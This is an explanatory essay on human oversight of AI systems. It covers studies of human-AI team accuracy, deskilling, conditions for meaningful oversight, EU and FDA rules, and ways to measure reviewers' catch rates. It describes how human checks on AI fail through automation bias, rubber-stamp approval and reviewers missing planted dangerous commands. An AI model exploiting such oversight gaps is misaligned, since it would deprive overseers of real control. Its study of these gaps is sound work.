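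Most of the physicians may never have seen answers as good as those GPT-4 gave alone. The physicians could use the chatbot however they liked. To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers entered each full case with a prompt they had refined over several rounds. The physicians had no such prompt, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once before. Some of the gap probably comes from physicians asking the model worse questions, which better software could fix. The 92% score is also based on only three runs through the six cases, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over physicians without it runs from 2 to 30 points.

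A later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found no such gap. Its 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment in five cases based on real patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians with GPT-4 therefore matched the model, as in the Everett trial, but didn't measurably improve on it. They also took about two minutes longer per case than those without it. The scoring didn't deduct points for wrong answers, so some harmful additions could have gone uncounted, but separate ratings of likely harm differed little between the two groups of physicians.

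The clearest sign that people lower the quality of AI work comes from business tasks. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks such as revising a report or interpreting a statistical test. Participants worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models of varying strength. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay. Merali also had the models do some of the tasks alone.

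On the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the grades were roughly as follows:

| Who did the work | Average grade |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with a weaker model | 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People with one of the strongest models | 4.3 |

The best models averaged more than 6.0 alone. People's work with AI stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used, which was better than the weaker models did alone but well below the strongest. Merali concludes that people can improve only work that is slightly better than their own, and that they lower the quality of anything much better towards their own level.

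That may be what happened, but Merali's experiment has the same weakness as Goh's, because participants had a chatbot rather than a finished draft. Some may have asked for help with one paragraph and never seen the model's full solution. Others may have stopped when the result seemed good enough, even though they had $15 to gain from a better grade. Either would produce the plateau without anyone making a good draft worse. The tasks also included all the relevant facts. In a real company, a manager often knows things that aren't in the documents, such as which client is about to leave, and can improve a draft by adding them.

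The plateau doesn't appear in every kind of work. In an earlier experiment, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, and grades rose with stronger models, by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Perhaps translators benefited more because they give the model the whole text and so get a complete translation. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, which fits the idea that a person's own skill limits how much they add to or take from the AI's work.

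### What the meta-analysis found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone and how well the two did together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The first result is more relevant to a clinic whose doctors will make the decision anyway. If the clinic could legally and safely let the AI decide, the second result suggests that involving a doctor would often reduce accuracy.

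When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

Human-AI combinations were less accurate than the better partner alone when the task was to decide something, such as whether a review was fake, but did slightly better on average when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks alone could be due to chance, since only about a tenth of the results came from them.

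One explanation is that a person and an AI can divide up creative work. A writer can choose the argument and let the model write the sentences, as Hosanagar and Ahn's ideas group did with stories. A decision has fewer parts to divide, so the person mostly has to choose between two answers.

The experiments in the meta-analysis are old for this field, and many used simple prediction software. Merali's later tasks were mostly creative in this sense, yet people working with the strongest models still did worse than those models did alone. This suggests that which partner is stronger matters more than whether the task is to create or decide. As models improve, the AI will be the stronger partner in more tasks, and teams could on average fall further behind AI alone even while they improve.

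### Checkers who no longer do the work

All these results come from people who still had their skills. A doctor who has approved an AI's diagnoses for five years may no longer notice errors they would have caught at the start. This loss of ability is called deskilling. If this happens, people gradually get worse at checking the AI author's work, and an hour-long experiment can't detect the decline.

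People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. A shop owner who can't program can still see that a website charges the wrong price. But checking requires much of the same skill as doing the work when the evidence is hard to interpret or something is missing. For example, a doctor who no longer thinks of the right diagnosis can't notice that an AI's draft list omits it.

How much the loss of skill matters also depends on how good the AI is. Suppose the doctors in the earlier prescription example become less skilled and catch 20% of the AI author's errors instead of 30%. The final error rate rises from 4.45% to 4.95%. But if the AI also improves and gets 2% of drafts wrong instead of 5%, the final rate falls to about 2.6%. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of skill in exchange for fewer errors, much as people accepted that calculators would make them worse at long division.

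The calculation looks worse if the AI stops working for a week or starts making a new kind of mistake that only a skilled doctor would recognise. The better the AI normally performs, the longer it may take anyone to notice that the doctors have lost the skill.

### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw boxes around suspicious spots on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021, then used it in some examinations, depending on the date.

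In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 how often doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before and after:

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

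In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the software caused the whole drop, it made even experts worse at detection within a few months.

That is quite uncertain, because the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used the software. The patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments didn't account for. The doctors were also busier, since total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and a hurried doctor may find fewer adenomas.

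The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of software helps doctors find more adenomas, but these doctors found fewer with it than they had before it arrived. Either their own detection had fallen so far that the software couldn't make up for it, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. The second possibility would also explain some of the drop without AI.

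Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their ability but become used to waiting for a box, and so searched less carefully on days when none could appear. A reminder or a few weeks without the software might fix that habit, while lost ability would take retraining. The study didn't follow the doctors for long enough to tell which had happened.

The study also matters for AI critics because the doctor still carried out the whole examination. The software added boxes during the search, much like the marks on a mammogram, rather than writing a report for the doctor to approve. If this kind of help can weaken people's skills, having a person do the work isn't enough to protect those skills. But the boxes could appear before the doctor had noticed anything, so a critic that waits for the person's judgement might do less harm.

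### Does working first preserve skill?

There is some evidence that it can, though most of it concerns people who were still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT and would give students the answer. The other had instructions to give hints instead, and information from teachers about common mistakes.

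During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. All of them then took a mathematics exam without AI. Compared with students who had never had AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower, and those who had received hints scored about the same. Having to work out the answer seems to have prevented the harm, but the much higher practice scores with hints didn't lead to higher exam scores.

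Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 experiment. They asked 52 developers to complete a task using a software library new to them, with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were keener to learn.

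The most encouraging evidence for people already doing a job comes from Nairobi, where clinicians with AI Consult gradually got fewer red grades on the model's first check. A critic that comments after each step may teach as well as correct. But the clinicians knew the check was coming, and may partly have learned to write notes that the model grades well. The study didn't test them after taking the tool away.

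Research on airline pilots suggests that, to keep their skills, staying mentally engaged while a machine works matters more than doing everything by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft and read its instruments well, though many rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

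If the same is true of doctors, those who work through a case before reading an AI's draft might keep more skill than those who write a careless plan and wait for an AI critic to flag problems. None of these studies tests this directly. A better experiment would randomly assign experienced professionals to spend a year either drafting first or checking AI drafts, then test both groups on the same cases without AI. The study by Lee, Yin and Jia came close to this design, but it measured people's confidence and sense of ownership after a short task, not their ability.

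Organisations that use AI authors could check for skill loss without waiting for that experiment. They could regularly have staff work through old cases with known answers, without AI, and compare the results from year to year. Practising on old cases also avoids giving real patients worse diagnoses to keep doctors in practice. At the rates in Microsoft's emergency cases, having physicians diagnose a tenth of patients alone would mean about three fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

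## What makes human oversight meaningful

Testing staff on old cases shows whether they still have the skill to check an AI's work, but skill isn't enough. Even excellent doctors can't protect patients from the AI's mistakes if they have only 20 seconds to review each draft or if their corrections never reach the record.

Oversight is meaningful when the person's own judgement can change the result and does so when the machine is wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that this takes power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes staying attentive) and intentions that fit the role. An organisation can check for these by breaking them into five more concrete conditions:

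| The person needs | One way to check |
|---|---|
| Competence | Give them similar cases without AI and count their errors |
| Information | See whether they can open the evidence behind the AI's answer |
| Time | Compare the time they spend per case with the time a careful check takes |
| Authority | Trace their recent rejections and count how many took effect |
| Motive | Compare what it costs them to reject a wrong answer with what it costs to approve it |

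*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes similar checks for software security. A person can seem to have authority without having it, as when a stop button doesn't work or a workplace ignores whatever the checker does. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option". Motive is easy to overlook because it often depends on the job and not the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the checker's job more satisfying, which could improve people's intentions but wouldn't offset such targets.

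A person can meet all five conditions and still miss the AI's errors, for example because they share its blind spots. Gaube and colleagues therefore judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The person's disagreement has to improve the results, not just change them, since rejecting drafts at random would also change them.

### Two extreme cases

Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions and obeys every flag that an AI critic raises. As in the earlier example, the critic flags 160 of them, 70 correctly and 90 wrongly. The AI decides those 160 cases, and the other 840 prescriptions stand only because it didn't flag them. The doctor's skill still matters for the 840, but nobody is overseeing the AI, even though a person wrote every prescription first.

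A doctor who accepts every flag the AI critic raises may still be checking each one carefully. If the critic were always right, careful checking would lead the doctor to accept every flag. The clinic could test whether the doctor is checking by adding a few incorrect flags and seeing whether the doctor rejects them.

Suppose an AI drafts every treatment plan, but the reviewing doctor reads the patient's record and writes a plan before opening the draft. If the two plans differ, the doctor returns to the record and decides which is right. The AI is the author, but the oversight is meaningful because the draft can't influence the doctor's first judgement. It would stop being meaningful if the doctor deferred to the AI whenever they disagreed.

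Whether human oversight is meaningful depends on what the person has seen before forming a view and what happens when the person and the AI disagree, not just on whether the AI is critic or author. But redoing every task without seeing the AI's work takes as long as working without AI, so few organisations that buy an AI author to save time will do it.

### The argument for AI as critic

In ordinary use, using AI as a critic arguably keeps human oversight more meaningful, because the person has already formed a judgement when the AI comments.

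One objection is that a doctor who expects the critic to catch mistakes may put little judgement into the initial plan. The doctor could write down whatever comes to mind, or copy a plan from another AI. But the initial plan is on record, so a hospital can measure whether these plans get worse after it introduces the critic. In Nairobi, they seem to have improved. When a doctor signs an AI's draft instead, there is no record of what the doctor would have decided alone.

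The argument also depends on the person's judgement standing when the critic is silent or mistaken. But people can take silence as approval, and an incorrect flag can lead a doctor to abandon a correct plan. A critic gains even more authority if people must write a justification to ignore a flag but not to follow it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people might not override a system they know to be wrong if they would have to file a report and can't think of a good explanation.

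The harm such a form does depends on how many flags are false. Suppose the form raises the share of correct flags the doctor acts on from 80% to 95%, and the share of false flags from 5% to 30%. With 70 correct flags and 90 false ones, the doctor fixes about 10 more errors but spoils more than 20 additional sound prescriptions. With only 10 false flags, the form would do more good than harm.

Removing all pressure isn't a good answer either, since reviewers thought the Nairobi clinicians' responses to red alerts were usually unjustified. A fairer design would have the doctor give a short reason for either accepting or dismissing a serious flag, or have a colleague review a random sample of both kinds of decision. The doctor would still have to think about the flag, but accepting it would be no easier than dismissing it.

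One argument for using AI as a critic rather than an author is that an AI draft passes by default if nobody checks it. An organisation can change that default, for instance by making a draft expire unless a doctor approves it. But this protects patients only from drafts that nobody opens, because a doctor can approve a draft in a second without checking it. A stronger rule would require the doctor to enter the diagnosis and dose before seeing the draft. This works because the doctor judges those points first, as they would with AI as the critic, so it supports the argument more than it undermines it.

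A more serious objection is that the person's default may be worse than the AI's. In Microsoft's emergency cases, the AI scored 33 points higher than physicians, so letting the physicians' judgements stand would mean many more wrong diagnoses. The argument offers no good answer to this objection because it is about who decides, not how often they are right. A hospital might accept a small loss of accuracy to keep a doctor who can notice an unfamiliar kind of failure, but a loss that large would be very hard to justify.

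Some tasks are also too numerous or too fast for people to do first. Nobody can decide by hand whether to block each suspicious connection during an attack on a computer network. Checking the AI's output afterwards may not work either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch AI agents' errors and that people need to supervise the agents as they work. Ghanem replies that people should decide earlier, by setting limits on what the AI may do without asking. For example, they might let it block a connection for an hour but not permanently. The person still makes a real judgement, but about a class of actions rather than each one.

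### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

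- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers information and authority fairly well. Sterz and colleagues point out that another article requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They find little in the Act about motive, though its large penalties give companies a reason to comply. They also criticise Article 14 for naming only one bias, and for mentioning the system's output but not its input.

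Being aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Skitka's flight experiment, learning about the bias beforehand didn't reduce omission errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require people to form a view before they see the AI's answer, so a hospital could comply whether the AI writes the first answer or critiques a person's.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But both can see the match before they judge it, so the AI is still the author and they are checking its work, and the same resemblance could mislead them both. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their freedom.

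These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Once human oversight requirements apply, regulators will need a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer had training and that a stop button exists. In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers detect wrong outputs and override them accurately.

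A checklist takes few resources, but an organisation could pass it while its staff approve everything. An experiment measures whether oversight works, but it needs expert researchers, its results may not hold in another workplace, and it may need repeating whenever the system or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the checklist's results are unclear. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be safer to require at least a small experiment for the riskiest systems.

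### The US test for medical software

US law uses human review to help decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets four criteria. Software that analyses medical images fails one of them, so AI that reads mammograms is still regulated as a device, no matter how carefully radiologists check it.

Another criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts for each patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

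Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion that clinicians be able to review its reasons, because they probably wouldn't have time. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has added language about weighing both time pressure and the degree of automation when applying this criterion. The FDA also warns that automation bias gets worse when clinicians have to act urgently.

AI in either role can avoid medical device regulation. The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug interaction alerts, which fit the critic role. Software that acts as an author by recommending a single treatment or diagnosis doesn't strictly qualify. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. One of its examples is software that produces a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which a clinician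 then reviews, revises and finalises.

Under the FDA's exemption test, software must give clinicians the information and time to check its output, but clinicians don't have to check it. A doctor might sign a draft in five seconds without opening the sources it cites, and the software could still qualify. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. Because exempt software avoids the FDA's device requirements, patients depend more on the clinician's review, yet nobody has to show that this review works.

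### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks requiring people to oversee these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, which lets both the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid blame.

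Encouraging people to override the algorithm more often doesn't make oversight meaningful, since they also override correct answers. Working conditions make oversight harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

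Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, citing studies in which people did identify automated systems' errors. They argue against dismissing oversight before establishing what makes it effective. Worledge's law students caught most of their assistant's mistakes, which supports this reply, though they had more time than court staff do. Oversight can work under some conditions, so there is good reason to require the evidence Green wants.

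Another reply is that checkers might do better if they judged each case before seeing the algorithm's answer. Sterz and colleagues credit this idea partly to Green. In the earlier experiments, judging first reduced some errors but also made people reject more correct advice, so an agency would still have to test the approach.

Institutional review also can't catch individual mistakes. When an agency reviews and approves a benefits algorithm in January, it can't foresee that the algorithm will misread one family's income in June. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce the rules. The person correcting outputs may still miss most errors, but the developers and compliance staff have a chance to discover this.

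Green and the critics of this view have to rely on limited evidence. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

### Measuring oversight

An organisation can collect better evidence from its own work by seeding errors, which is the most direct test of whether people notice mistakes. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends starting from a verified answer, introducing one known error, and comparing results under neutral instructions with those under an explicit request to audit. With human reviewers, this comparison would help separate those who can't find the error from those who can but don't normally look for it.

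Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's real errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. A reviewer who misses 60% of the AI's errors and 40% of the others has a ratio of 1.5, which suggests that the reviewer and the AI share blind spots.

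Override accuracy is the share of a person's rejections of AI outputs that were correct. It leaves out the wrong answers the person accepted, so it can be high even when they miss most errors. It can also be high because the AI raises many false alarms. About 96% of the AI recalls that the London arbitrators rejected were of women without cancer, but the arbitrators also rejected 93 recalls of women who had cancer.

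Blind samples measure oversight more fully. For example, a clinic could randomly select 200 AI-drafted plans after the usual review. Another doctor would work through the same cases without seeing the drafts or the reviewer's decisions, and a third would settle any differences. The clinic could then count how many AI errors the reviewer corrected, how many they missed and how many correct drafts they made worse. If the AI instead critiqued a doctor's plan, the clinic could compare the original plan, the final plan and the blind answer in the same way. But if 4% of drafts are wrong, the sample will contain only about eight errors, so the clinic would still need to insert deliberate errors to estimate the share that reviewers catch.

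Some errors become visible only later. For AI used in research and development, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes randomly sampling past outputs and recording what kind of human review each one had, what defects it contained, how serious they were and how long they took to discover.

Speed and confidence are poor substitutes for these measures. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

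### What a 98% approval rate can show

Many organisations already record how often people approve an AI's work. Suppose a reviewer approves 980 of 1,000 drafts unchanged and rejects 20. The table shows the most errors those rejections could have caught:

| Wrong drafts in 1,000 | Most the reviewer could have caught | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
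| 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% |

A reviewer who approves 98% of 1,000 drafts rejects only 20. If 100 of the drafts were wrong, the reviewer let at least 80 of them through. A 98% approval rate can therefore prove that checking is poor when the AI's error rate is known to be high, but it can't prove that checking is good, because the 20 rejected drafts might all have been sound.

Two reviewers with the same approval rate can leave different numbers of errors. If 40 drafts are wrong, one reviewer might reject 20 of them and replace them with correct plans, leaving 20 errors. Another might reject one wrong draft and 19 sound ones, correct the wrong draft, and replace the sound ones with wrong ones. That would leave 58 errors, compared with 40 if no one had reviewed the drafts.

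The figure means even less if the clinic counts edited drafts as approved, because the reviewer could have corrected hundreds of them. Forcing people to reject more wouldn't help either, since they could meet a target by rejecting sound work. Anthropic's 97% approval rate for coding agents' commands was similarly ambiguous until the company tested people with planted commands.

### Assigning roles by risk

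An organisation doesn't have to choose one arrangement for all its work. Ghanem proposes deciding how much freedom to give an AI based on how much harm a mistake would do, how easily people could undo it, how quickly someone has to act, whether an independent test exists, and whether an attacker could influence the AI. In software security, this gives roles such as these:

| Task | The AI's role | The person's role |
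|---|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts | Does it alone | Checks whether the rankings drift over time |
| Blocking suspicious traffic temporarily | Acts within set limits | Sets the limits and checks a sample |
| Changing code that controls logins | Drafts the change | Forms an independent judgement, then approves or rejects it |
| Deciding what the software should do | May draft options | Decides |

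Ghanem considers reversibility the most important of these factors. If an AI wrongly blocks a customer for ten minutes, the company can apologise and restore access, but it can't take back leaked passwords.

Ghanem also predicts that when an AI takes a very large number of actions, checking a sample will catch a larger share of its errors than having people approve each one. Simple arithmetic makes this doubtful. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day, 100 of them wrong, and one person has eight hours to check them. The person could spend about three seconds on every action, or three minutes on each action in a sample of 160. The sample would contain only one or two errors, so checking every action would find more as long as the person noticed at least 2% of the errors. Anthropic's testers did better than that even late in their sessions, when they refused about 5% of the dangerous commands.

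Checking a sample is useful mainly because three minutes may be enough to work out why an error happened, and fixing the cause can prevent hundreds more. A sample also gives a more reliable estimate of the AI's error rate. But checking a sample stops few errors before they take effect, so it suits actions that people can undo.

Another design divides cases by how certain the AI is. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. If the set has one answer, the system uses it automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate. But a person who can choose only from the set can't correct the AI when the right answer is missing, and when the set has only one answer, nobody checks it.

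Any design that assigns roles by risk can fail if the AI misjudges the risk, much as a mammogram with too low a risk score gets one fewer human reading. People should therefore set the rules for sorting tasks and do a random sample of the "low-risk" tasks themselves, without seeing the AI's answers.
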